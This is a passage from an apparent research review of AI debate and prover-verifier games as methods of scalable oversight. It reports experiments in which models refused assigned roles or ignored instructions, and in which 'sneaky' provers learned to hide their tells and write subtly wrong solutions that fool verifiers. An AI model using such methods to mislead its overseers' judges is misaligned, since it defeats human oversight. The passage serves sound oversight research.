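Another judge ignores giveaways and weighs the arguments. It is right 65% of the time on both the original debates and the later ones, which is five points lower than the first judge on the original debates and 14 points higher on the later ones. A researcher who chose between the two judges by their accuracy at the end of judge training would pick the wrong one. Testing the judges on new questions wouldn't help, because the same debaters would give themselves away on those too.

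A judge could also rely on giveaways when there are any and on arguments otherwise. Its accuracy would start at 79% and fall to about 66%, which is a large drop, but the judge would still be useful. Noticing giveaways does lasting harm only if it keeps the judge from learning to weigh arguments.

### Why supervised training may prefer the shortcut

With enough data and a capable enough model, supervised training should produce the judge that uses both. It may stop short because the giveaway is easier to learn and reduces the training loss by more. The usual loss for one debate is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer. In the illustration, the average losses are:

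| Judge | Giveaways in 40% of debates | Giveaways in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uses only giveaways | 0.416 | 0.679 |
| Weighs only arguments | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| Uses both | 0.388 | 0.634 |

For an undecided judge, learning to spot giveaways lowers the loss by 0.277, about six times as much as learning to weigh arguments (0.046). Once the judge relies on giveaways, learning to weigh arguments lowers the loss by only a further 0.027.

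This loss strongly favours certainty, and a concession allows the judge to be certain. Measured by accuracy, the shortcut beats weighing arguments only if giveaways appear in more than 30% of debates. Measured by the loss, it wins as soon as they appear in about 7%. (The calculation assumes that the judge is 65% confident in every verdict it bases on arguments. If its confidence rose and fell with the strength of the evidence, weighing arguments would look better.)

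Concessions also look similar from one question to the next, while the evidence differs each time, so the judge probably needs fewer examples to learn to recognize a concession than to learn to check a claim.

### What debaters learn from such a judge

If each debater's reward is the judge's credence in its answer, a debater that gives itself away gets almost nothing. In all other debates, the giveaway judge is undecided and each debater gets 0.5. The debater with the wrong answer therefore averages 0.3, which it can raise to 0.5 by no longer giving itself away.

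Nothing else the debater writes affects its reward, so a quotation that settles the question earns the same 0.5 as an irrelevant one. Training debaters against this judge would quickly remove the giveaways, and the reward would then contain almost no information about which arguments are better. If the judge is frozen, the debaters stop improving. A researcher would see judge accuracy fall as the debaters became more persuasive, and might wrongly conclude that debate favours liars.

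A judge that reacts to concessions also gives debaters a reason to fake them. On any question, a debater can claim that its opponent has effectively conceded. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the unopposed proposer learned to do something similar, writing lines for an imaginary critic who could find no flaws, even though nobody had trained its judge on known answers.

### Which order of training removes the giveaway

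Training a judge on frozen debaters is the riskiest schedule. The debaters fail to argue their assigned side as often in the last batch as in the first, so the judge can use these failures as a shortcut throughout its training. The problem appears only when the debaters start training against the finished judge.

Training the debaters first, against a fixed judge that has not been trained on known answers, avoids this problem. Any sensible judge will usually rule against a debater that concedes, so conceding earns a low reward from the first step. Once concessions are rare, the researchers can train the judge on debates between the improved debaters.

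Two results suggest this would work. Kenton and colleagues trained critics against a frozen judge, and the critics often conceded early in training but rarely later. Khan and colleagues sampled 16 candidate arguments and kept the most persuasive. The candidates for the wrong answer varied more in how persuasive GPT-4-Turbo rated them than those for the right answer did. The researchers think many of the wrong-answer candidates were poor and that the selection discarded them.

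However, this order may let the debaters learn to exploit the fixed judge during the first phase. Researchers can limit this by ending the phase once giveaways are rare. Any tricks the debaters have learned will then appear in the judge's training debates, where the judge can learn from the known answers that those tricks don't indicate a correct answer.

With simultaneous or alternating training, giveaways become rarer as the debaters improve, so the judge must learn to rely on something else. It will adapt more slowly if its training data includes debates from the earliest debaters. Researchers who train a judge on saved copies of the debaters from many stages should therefore leave out copies that often concede.

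Reinforcement learning can't fix a model that always refuses to defend the wrong answer, because it works by making the model's better speeches more likely, and here there are only refusals. Such a model first needs examples of someone defending a wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues provided these by having their debaters imitate speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo.

### Rewarding the assigned answer

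These schedules work only if the reward depends on the answer a debater was told to defend. Suppose the debater assigned the mutiny argues for the storm instead, and the judge gives the storm a credence of 0.95. The debater's reward should be 0.05, the judge's credence in the mutiny. If the software inferred the debater's position from its speech, it would reward the debater with 0.95 for switching sides. Both debaters would soon learn to argue for whichever answer the judge already preferred.

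Radhakrishnan's reward in the Anthropic experiment follows this rule, because it depends on the assigned answer whatever the speech argued.

Kenton and colleagues told proposers to give wrong answers but didn't tie the reward to that assignment. The proposers learned to ignore the instruction, which was good in that setting because the researchers wanted correct answers. In a debate with assigned positions, the same reward would leave one side undefended.

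Researchers can safely leave debates in which one side refuses to argue out of the judge's training data, but they should keep them in the debaters' data, with the low reward given for refusing. Otherwise refusing carries no penalty. In the zero-sum version of the reward, where losing gives a negative score, a debater that expects to lose would then do better by refusing.

### What the experiments show

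The experiments closest to this problem show that debaters abandon wrong answers and that this makes judges more accurate, so it is reasonable to infer that a judge trained on known answers could learn the shortcut. None of the experiments measured whether one had, so the size of the danger is unknown.

In an experiment described in the appendices of their paper, Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They concluded that concessions inflate accuracy and that researchers shouldn't use accuracy to choose between debater prompts. Their main judges had no training on known answers, so the result shows how informative concessions are, but not what a judge would learn from being trained on them.

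They did train one judge on known answers, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. It became about as accurate as an untrained Claude 2.1, a stronger model. Before training, they removed the human judge's last remarks from the transcripts, because these often revealed which way the judge was leaning and the model might learn to exploit that clue. But the experiment provides little evidence about concessions, since the debaters were people trying to win.

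Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, which fits the idea that selecting for persuasiveness removes giveaways. The researchers suggest that the models started out good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side had more to gain from selection. Accuracy rose in debate, so if the judge lost some useful giveaways there, better evidence from the debaters outweighed that loss.

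*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, from New York University's Alignment Research Group, describes human judges using the same clues. In two small pilots in 2024, five people who couldn't program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. GPT-4-Turbo argued in the first pilot, and the judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. One judge explained a decision by saying that a debater had argued for its opponent's answer in two turns. Another noted that a debater had admitted its own answer was implausible.

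Some of the arguments were so weak that they revealed the correct answer. One program counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", and the consultant had to argue that "Hello world" contained one. The consultant said the text met the condition through "a unique, conceptual logic". The judge took this as a sign that the consultant had no real evidence.

The second pilot used Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone and switched to the correct side on easy questions. The researchers dropped the project because they couldn't get models to argue well enough for wrong answers. They didn't count this against debate because, in their view, a test can't show whether debate protects against liars if a liar arguing alone almost never fools a non-expert.

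Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer told to give a wrong answer sometimes revealed its instructions, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A critic told to mislead the judge often missed obvious errors or accepted plainly flawed mathematics. This was before training, and the judge stayed frozen throughout. The drop in critics' concessions is also an imperfect example, because some of the early concessions followed the default prompt, which told critics to confirm correct solutions.

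Before any reinforcement learning, Radhakrishnan checked whether the debaters could produce reasonable arguments for both right and wrong answers, looking mainly for refusals and obviously confused reasoning. The debaters passed, though the Anthropic update gives no counts. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the judge's later improvement, but the check could have missed a slight difference in how confidently the debaters argued. Even debaters who argue their side can have a habit that marks the wrong answer, as the stock opening did.

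Radhakrishnan quotes features of Bowman and Lanham's agenda in which the judge trains on known answers with a fixed population of debaters. This setup leaves room for the shortcut, but the quoted features don't mention debaters that abandon their side. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noted that training for honesty may hamper a debater assigned the wrong answer, and they suggested fine-tuning judges on debates. Anyone who does this with the same debaters would need to check for the shortcut.

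### Getting debaters to argue both sides

The simplest way to reduce giveaways before training starts is to give both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that different prompts always produced large, detectable differences in style or formatting. A judge trained on known answers could learn those differences even if neither debater conceded.

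The choice of questions also affects whether debaters argue their assigned side. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY because a long story usually contains quotations that support the most tempting wrong answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, they found it much harder to make a persuasive case for a wrong answer, and rewording the prompts didn't stop debaters from conceding. Harder questions can help. In the second coding pilot, harder problems made Claude refuse less often, but the debater with the right answer also made many more mistakes.

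Small changes to the prompt noticeably affected how often models conceded. One minor change to the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Adding a message in which the debater repeated its assigned answer made Claude 2.1 concede less. Using a second model to criticise a draft made concessions more common, because its criticism sometimes included requests for evidence that didn't exist. Khan and colleagues then told the critic to help the debater build a case without such evidence.

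They also recommend choosing prompts by Elo rating, averaged over both sides of each question. A debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the wrong answer makes the judge look accurate but loses half its debates, so its rating falls.

In the coding project, a separate copy of Claude altered a step-by-step record of the program's execution to support the wrong output, and the debater defending that output received the altered record in its prompt. Its arguments improved slightly at best. The researchers thought a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to avoid lying or misleading, might do better, but they didn't have a good one.

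### Testing a judge for the shortcut

A researcher can look for the shortcut by removing either the arguments or the giveaways and seeing how much accuracy falls. In the illustration, the three judges would score as follows:

| Test | Uses only giveaways | Weighs only arguments | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| Arguments hidden, stance shown | 70% | 50% | 70% |
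| Debates with giveaways removed | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Debates by later debaters | 51% | 65% | 66% |

To hide the arguments, the researcher replaces each speech with a short label showing whether the debater defended its answer, conceded, refused or switched sides. If the judge is almost as accurate with the labels as with the full debates, it is getting little from the arguments. The judge might do worse with the labels just because the format is unfamiliar, so a better test would train a separate judge on the labels alone and use its accuracy as a baseline.

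The most informative test is to remove the debates with giveaways, because this separates a judge that also weighs arguments from one that can't. Refusals are easy to find, but feeble speeches are harder to identify, so someone who doesn't know the correct answers should rate whether each speech makes a serious attempt. The remaining debates will probably be harder than average, since debaters are less likely to concede when they are unsure of the answer. An untrained judge should therefore read the same debates for comparison.

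Testing the judge on later debaters comes closest to how it will be used. But a drop in accuracy on those debates is evidence of the shortcut only if the judge also does badly on early debates without giveaways, since new tricks or more convincing quotations could also cause the drop.

Researchers could also edit individual speeches, as Khan and colleagues did to test whether their judge relied on verified quotations. On 150 questions, they changed one debater's quotations from verified to unverified, and accuracy hardly moved. After they rewrote the judge's prompt, the same change made a large difference. To test for the shortcut, a researcher could insert "I admit my answer is less likely" into a strong speech for the right answer and leave the evidence unchanged. If that sentence often reverses the verdict, the judge is giving it too much weight.

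### Should a debater have to defend a falsehood?

A debater's reluctance to argue its assigned side is useful evidence. The debater has read the story and the judge hasn't, so if the debater won't defend the mutiny, the mutiny is probably the wrong answer. On this view, a judge that ignores a concession discards useful information.

This is a good argument for using concessions when someone needs an answer today from a model that has no incentive to mislead them. But asking the model directly is easier. When Kenton and colleagues did this, their debater model answered 88% of the reading questions correctly. Debate is supposed to help when people can't simply trust the model's answer.

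A concession shows the judge only what the debater believes. A mistaken debater may concede when it is assigned the right answer, and the judge will repeat the mistake. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model always conceded when assigned the wrong answer, its judge would be 100% accurate. The debates would still be useless for questions that neither people nor the model can answer. A model that wanted to mislead the judge wouldn't concede. Khan and colleagues tested models trained to be honest, and they caution that debate may not work as well with deceptive ones.

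The other objection is that assigning positions could make a model more willing to mislead people outside debates, because half of all speeches defend a false answer and training rewards the persuasive ones. The judge knows that the positions are assigned, so the debater isn't misrepresenting its own opinion, but the habit of defending false answers could still spread beyond debates. None of these experiments tested whether it does. A developer could reduce the risk by using separate models as debaters and never deploying them. Their debates could still train a judge, which could then score the deployed model's answers.

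Another possibility is to reward a debater for persuading the judge of the truth. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic whenever the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic had no reason to argue for a falsehood, but it learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or noisy. The method also needs a known answer for every question.

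### Letting debaters choose their side

In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2024 by reusing debates with assigned positions and treating the debater whose answer matched the model's own choice as the one that had chosen. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its preferred answer without an opponent.

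Judges in open debate were much more likely than judges in open consultancy to notice when the model had chosen the wrong answer. They did slightly worse when it had chosen correctly, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of the right answer. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the reading tasks, where the model was usually right. But the errors that judges catch in open debate may matter more for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

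The judges in that study couldn't tell which debater had chosen its side. If they could, a judge trained on known answers could learn a new shortcut, which is to always side with the debater that chose. It would be right on 88% of the reading questions without considering the arguments. The debaters' rewards would then no longer depend on what they wrote, and the model would earn full reward for all its existing mistakes.

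In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic is free to agree or disagree with the solution and explains why. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model debating and a weaker one judging. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two.

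Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. For the three pairs that improved, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges also scored within three points of the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They may have been following the critic's stance, or the critic's reasons may have led them to the same conclusion. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the first message contained both the stance and the reasons, but showing judges only the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would separate them.

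The judges' written reasoning may help explain why three pairs succeeded and two did not. In the successful pairs, judges that reached a correct verdict had usually worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. In the other two, they did so less often when a critic was present. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the share of correct verdicts reached this way fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

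None of these judges had been trained. The debater models were 76% to 91% accurate at checking solutions, so a judge trained on known answers could do well by copying the critic's stance. That would work until the critic began training to persuade the judge, after which its stance might no longer match its own assessment of the solution.

Another problem is that debaters who both choose their side freely will often agree. If each chooses the right answer 88% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 79% of two-answer questions, including about 1.4% of questions where both are wrong. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are probably both wrong more often than that, up to 12% of the time if they always choose alike. A debate most needs to expose these shared errors, but neither debater argues against them. The critics in the experiment by Elasky and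 colleagues had this weakness. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and rarely invented objections to correct ones.

The reward must also cover cases where the debaters agree. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that under the constant-sum reward, a critic that is free to agree learns to attack every time. When they allowed draws in preliminary runs, the results were no better than training without a critic. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had suggested that letting both debaters choose which side to argue might make judges more accurate.

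The best compromise for training a judge may be to let the proposer choose its answer and require the critic always to object. The proposer then never has to defend an answer it rejects, and the critic takes the same stance in every debate, so the judge can't learn anything from that stance. The critic can still reveal that a solution is correct by objecting to it half-heartedly. Researchers would therefore need to train the critic until its objections to correct and incorrect solutions sound equally committed before they use its debates to train the judge.

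## Committing to a judging rule or adapting to the debaters

A judge trained on known answers learns to make its best guess about each debate, given how the current debaters behave. A judge can instead commit to a rule, such as ruling against any debater who uses a false quotation, even when it thinks that debater is probably right. Courts do something similar when they exclude illegally obtained evidence. The evidence might help them reach the right verdict, but excluding it gives the police a reason to gather evidence legally.

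Once debaters stop using the stock opening from Radhakrishnan's experiment, a best-guess judge has no reason to keep penalising it, but a committed judge still penalises it, even when a debater with the right answer uses it.

### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other player, the follower, sees it and picks the best reply, which the leader anticipates when choosing. When both players choose at once, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

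A judge leads if its rule is chosen for the behaviour it will produce in the debaters and is fixed before they train. It follows if it is trained to fit debaters who have already learned how to argue. Freezing a judge makes the debaters adapt to its rule, but the rule may still be a bad one for them to adapt to. If a judge trains on frozen debaters and they then train against it, the judge is used as a leader even though it learned its rule as a follower. Because the rule wasn't chosen with the debaters' response in mind, a shortcut the judge learned in the first phase can fail in the second.

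### Why an honest judge may teach debaters little

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (July 2020), Abram Demski asked what instructions a human judge should follow. Demski argued that the obvious instruction, to rule honestly for whichever side seems more likely to be right, gives debaters poor feedback early in training and poor incentives late in training.

Demski's example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 9, 2, 7, 6, 4 (invented numbers). Debater A says the total is 44 and debater B says it is 46. A claims that the first four numbers make 25 and the last four make 19. B has to dispute one of these and says the last four make 21. A splits them again, into 2 + 7 = 9 and 6 + 4 = 10, which the judge can check. Repeated halving lets the judge catch a false total without adding the whole list.

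Early in training, neither debater can do this reliably. An honest judge has no reason to believe that the first four numbers add up to 25 just because A says so, so A gains nothing by splitting the list. If B catches A in a false sum, this is only weak evidence for B's own total, because B makes mistakes too. The honest judge therefore rewards neither splitting the list nor catching false sums, the two skills that the debaters need to learn.

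The late problem arises when debaters choose their own answers. The debater who answers first can take the best answer, leaving the other to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater and assume that the second debater's criticisms are probably false. The judge may even consider a proven mistake irrelevant to the answer. Demski wrote a mock debate in which the first debater states a total, refuses to support it, and wins because first debaters are usually right. Such a judge would be very accurate, but its verdicts would no longer give the debaters a reason to argue well.

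Demski also considered two fixed rules and found problems with both. Under the first, every unanswered claim stands, as in some school debating, which gives the last speaker an advantage. Under the second, the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, so the safest strategy is to say very little, because each supporting claim is another chance to be caught.

### Christiano's rule for unchallenged claims

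Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied with a rule under which the judge uses its best guess when no time is left in the debate. If time remains, the judge assumes that a debater could have defended any claim the opponent didn't challenge. If the debaters disagree about a supporting claim, they hold a shorter debate on that claim alone. Under the rules OpenAI was using in its experiments at the end of 2019, the outcome of the shorter debate decided the whole contest.

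In the adding example, if B doesn't challenge the sums of 25 and 19, the judge adds them and rules for A. So B has a reason to challenge false sums, and A has a reason to give true ones. Debaters also have a reason to support their answers, because Christiano's judge prefers a debater who gives an unchallenged justification to one who gives none.

Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters often fail to challenge claims that nobody could defend. The rule commits the judge to treating debaters as more skilled than they are, so that they have a reason to become that skilled. He expected false justifications to work at first and to stop working once opponents learned to challenge them.

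This makes early judge accuracy a poor guide to whether the rule is good. For the same reason, training the judge on known answers could undo the rule. The judge would learn from early debates that unchallenged claims are often false and stop crediting them, so debaters would lose the incentive to challenge claims.

Even at the end of training, an unchallenged claim shows only that neither debater expected to gain much by disputing it. The claim might be true, or its flaw might be too hard to find. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can infer from such claims, but he didn't think the lack of a more precise answer was holding up experiments at the time.

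Demski also objected that debaters who know when a debate will end can make indefensible claims in their last speech. Christiano answered that a judge shouldn't accept a final claim unless it is plausible on its face, and that uncertainty about the claim should carry through to everything that depends on it.

### When the judge gets used to good answers

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, preferred an honest judge. Kosoy suggested solving the early problem by giving debaters other things to learn from, such as debates between people. Assigning each debater one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question largely removes the late problem as well, because the judge doesn't know in advance which side is right. Demski agreed that this helped a lot.

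However, Kosoy worried that if debaters choose their answers, a judge used to good answers would give them high scores and stop scrutinising the arguments. Invented numbers show how training could lead to this. If a proposer is right 98% of the time, a judge that assigns 98% to every answer without reading anything has an average loss of about 0.098. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the lowest possible average loss without reading would be 0.693. The maximum gain from learning to read the arguments is therefore about a seventh as large when the proposer is nearly always right. Balancing the judge's training data between right and wrong answers restores the incentive to read, but requires knowing which answers are right.

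Kosoy suggested a way to keep the judge from knowing which answer to trust. Two models each write an answer, and a coin flip that the judge can't see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the judge's credence in its answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that credence, so the opponent should write whatever will draw the judge away from the proponent's answer. Two other models then debate the answers without knowing the result of the coin flip. They may still guess it, and Demski had pointed out that debaters might argue about which answer was written to compete with the other.

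### A small game that never settles

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. A debater on the wrong side can use a stock phrase or leave it out, and the judge can favour the phrase or penalise it. The table gives the debater's chance of winning:

| | Judge favours the phrase | Judge penalises the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Debater uses the phrase | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Debater leaves it out | 0.30 | 0.35 |

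The judge's objective is to minimise this chance. The second row depends on the judge because the debater on the correct side sometimes uses the phrase too, so penalising it makes that debater lose some debates it would otherwise win.

Suppose the players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's latest choice:

1. The judge favours the phrase, so the debater uses it and wins 60% of the time.
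2. The judge learns that the phrase accompanies wrong answers and penalises it. The debater's chance falls to 10%.
3. The debater drops the phrase and wins 35%.
4. Now only debaters on the right side use the phrase, so the judge favours it again. The debater's chance falls to 30%, and it has a reason to bring the phrase back.

This repeats forever, because in every cell of the table one player would gain by switching. The game does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Let $f$ be the probability that the judge favours the phrase. The debater has no preference between using the phrase and leaving it out when

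$$0.6f + 0.1(1-f) = 0.3f + 0.35(1-f)$$

This gives $f = 5/11$, or about 0.45. The corresponding calculation for the debater shows that it uses the phrase with probability 1/11. In this mixed equilibrium, the debater wins about 32.7% of the time.

A judge that commits to always penalising the phrase holds the debater to 35%, which is slightly worse than the mix but far better than the 60% allowed by committing to favour the phrase. The judge could also commit to the mix, but it would need to know all four numbers to find the right proportions, whereas "penalise this phrase" is simple to state and enforce.

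If all four stages of the cycle last equally long, the debater wins 33.75% of the time on average, slightly less than against a judge committed to penalising the phrase. The danger depends on when researchers freeze the judge. If they then train debaters on questions without known answers, the wrong side can win up to 35% of the time against a judge frozen while penalising the phrase, and up to 60% against one frozen while favouring it. Researchers wouldn't see this problem in the accuracy measured at the moment of freezing, because the debater wins only 30% of the time before it adapts.

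### Replaying old debates and slowing one side down

Both remedies work by stopping a player from reacting only to its opponent's latest move. In the illustration, the judge does better by penalising the phrase if the wrong side uses it in more than one debate in eleven. If the judge trains on all past debates, including 100 in which the wrong side used the phrase, it will keep penalising the phrase until the collection contains 1,000 debates without it. The debater has no reason to use the phrase again before then.

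If the debater also trains against a collection of past judges, a procedure game theorists call fictitious play, the proportions of each choice over the whole history approach the mixed equilibrium. The latest judge may still switch back and forth, so to get the stability of the average, researchers would have to use a random selection of saved judges instead of the last one.

They can also update one side more slowly. Suppose the judge starts by favouring the phrase with probability 1 and changes that probability by only 0.01 per round, while the debater finds its best reply every round. After 55 rounds the probability reaches 0.45. It then moves between 0.45 and 0.46, and the debater wins about 33% of the time. The slower player in effect becomes the leader, because its opponent adapts to each of its moves before it makes the next.

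In this game it doesn't matter which side is slower, because a two-player game with opposed payoffs has the same mixed-equilibrium value whichever player leads. It can matter in other games.

### Prover-verifier games and the order of play

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game, the closest relative of debate in which researchers have tested the order of training. A verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. A more capable prover sends it a message that always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". In a good outcome, a prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and no prover can convince it of a false one.

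Anil and colleagues analyzed eight versions of the game, which differed in who chose a strategy first and when the players saw the question. Only the two in which the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, guarantee a good outcome at every equilibrium. The verifier can commit to accepting only proofs that it can check, and the prover's best reply is to supply such a proof whenever one exists.

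If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a good outcome is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing informative, because neither can improve the result alone. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, the analysis also fails, because the verifier can choose to always give that question's answer and never learn to check anything.

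When the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing about the correct answer. Suppose "yes" is correct for half the questions and the prover's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the verifier's probability for "yes". If the messages are informative, the verifier might assign 0.99 when "yes" is correct and 0.01 when it isn't, which gives an average loss of about 2.3. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier assigns 0.5 every time and the loss is 0.69.

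If the reward were the plain credence, the prover would gain nothing by either hiding or revealing information, because a calibrated verifier's average credence in "yes" is 0.5 in both cases. A debater with an assigned position faces a similar limit when the judge always recalibrates. A better strategy raises its reward only until the judge adjusts, and its average reward ends up equal to the share of debates in which it was assigned the right answer. By contrast, a proposer that chooses its own answers can raise its average reward by being right more often.

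Anil and colleagues tested their theory on two small tasks. In one, a verifier that can see only part of a 10-by-10 image has to determine the colour of a plus sign in it, guided by a prover. They trained the two networks with alternating updates, then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier still made no mistakes. When they optimised the messages directly instead, 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were correct. A verifier trained with a prover that was trained always to elicit the correct answer could be made to accept every false claim.

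High accuracy during training might only mean that the verifier had learned to detect what the researchers call the prover's "tell", the counterpart of a debater's giveaways. The test with a frozen verifier matters because the prover is trained further while the verifier stays fixed, which lets the prover learn to hide its tell.

The theory favours a verifier that leads, but on the simpler task the researchers updated the verifier five times for every prover update. This made the verifier the faster player, and so closer to a follower. Training still succeeded, so the update ratio alone may not determine the result, at least on a task so simple that the verifier found the right rule within about 400 steps.

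### Rounds of training at OpenAI

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the prover-verifier game to language models solving grade-school mathematics. A single model, with one set of weights, plays two prover roles that differ only in the prompt. The "helpful" prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the "sneaky" prover should convince it with wrong ones. The verifier scores a single solution at a time, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate.

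In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using known answers. They then freeze it and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning. Before the next round, they reset both models to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data carries over. It is an equal mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of each earlier round, balanced between right and wrong. The prover and verifier train on different problems.

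In Kirchner and colleagues' theory, the verifier is the leader, chosen to account for the prover's best reply. In practice, they train each verifier on solutions from past provers, then freeze it while the next prover learns to exploit its weaknesses. Replaying old solutions only approximates a leader, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this will find the intended equilibrium.

The verifier became harder to fool. In the main runs, where it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, the sneaky prover needed more steps in later rounds to write wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers against each frozen verifier, for up to 8,000 steps. After the initial round, none of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The smaller verifier from the main runs could be fooled until round four.

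Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and robustness didn't improve over the rounds when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. An early solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110 and makes several other mistakes. A later one, for a problem about covering 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon, is carefully laid out but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The error raises the number of gallons to buy from three to four.

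The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. As the rounds went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more quickly and accurately. The solutions of a model trained only to get correct answers became much harder for people to follow, but that model was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the prover trained against the verifier. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

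### Do the rewards hold each prover to its role?

In theory, any solution that fits the prover's role should earn more than any solution that doesn't. The reward behind the main results doesn't guarantee this. It compares each solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. An above-average solution earns the difference if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. With invented scores, the sneaky prover's rewards could be:

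| Sneaky prover's solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct, slightly above average | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.2 | −1 |
| Correct and very convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 |

A sneaky prover that breaks its role by writing a moderately convincing correct solution gets a reward of −0.3, which is better than the −1 for an unconvincing wrong one. The reward therefore encourages the prover to be convincing first and to fit its role second. In practice, the provers kept to their roles, and the sneaky prover's accuracy eventually fell below 10% in each round.

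Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gives the verifier's score to solutions that fit the prover's role and a fixed −2 to all others. It worked less well. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slower to make them convincing, and the verifier didn't become consistently harder to fool.

The researchers suspect that the stricter reward pushed the two roles into distinct styles. They trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. It could easily tell them apart throughout training under the stricter reward. Under the looser one, it could tell them apart by the end of the first round but was close to chance in the last. If the roles are easy to tell apart, the verifier can learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking its mathematics. Enforcing roles doesn't prevent the shortcut described in the previous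 section and can make it easier to learn.

They also ran a version with no roles, in which the prover just tried to raise its score. Once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, they added its solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data. The verifier generally took longer to fool in later rounds, so a judge can become more robust without a prover assigned to deceive it. But they found no clear improvement in how well people could check the solutions.

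### Later prover-verifier experiments

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. The researchers first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and a sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The system correctly answered 56.9% of 1,024 test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for the researchers' own version of the OpenAI method.

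The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. The reward therefore changes sign when the solver is wrong, so that a faithful translation is penalized more the more convincing it is. This again relies on known answers. The verifier trains on both old and new translations, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before. The translator trained for only two rounds, and the researchers didn't test whether people found its explanations easier to check, so the advantage in accuracy is better established than the gain in legibility.

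*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies similar roles to finding evidence. A helpful searcher looks for evidence from which a model can answer a question, while a sneaky searcher looks for evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the model wrongly declines to answer. In the simplified theory, the helpful searcher learns to choose the easiest sufficient evidence and the sneaky searcher the hardest. The sneaky role trains the model against excessive caution rather than gullibility.

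An untrained verifier can also do fairly well. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet succeeded in 6.1% of 198 attempts, or 9.1% when told that the verifier was smaller and to keep up a convincing defence. Neither model was trained on the outcomes, so these figures are a baseline and only weak evidence of how the verifier would do against a prover that had learned its weaknesses.

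### Does training reach the intended equilibrium?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues separated the question of whether nearly optimal play in debate is honest from the question of whether training can find such play. Most theory since then has addressed the first question.

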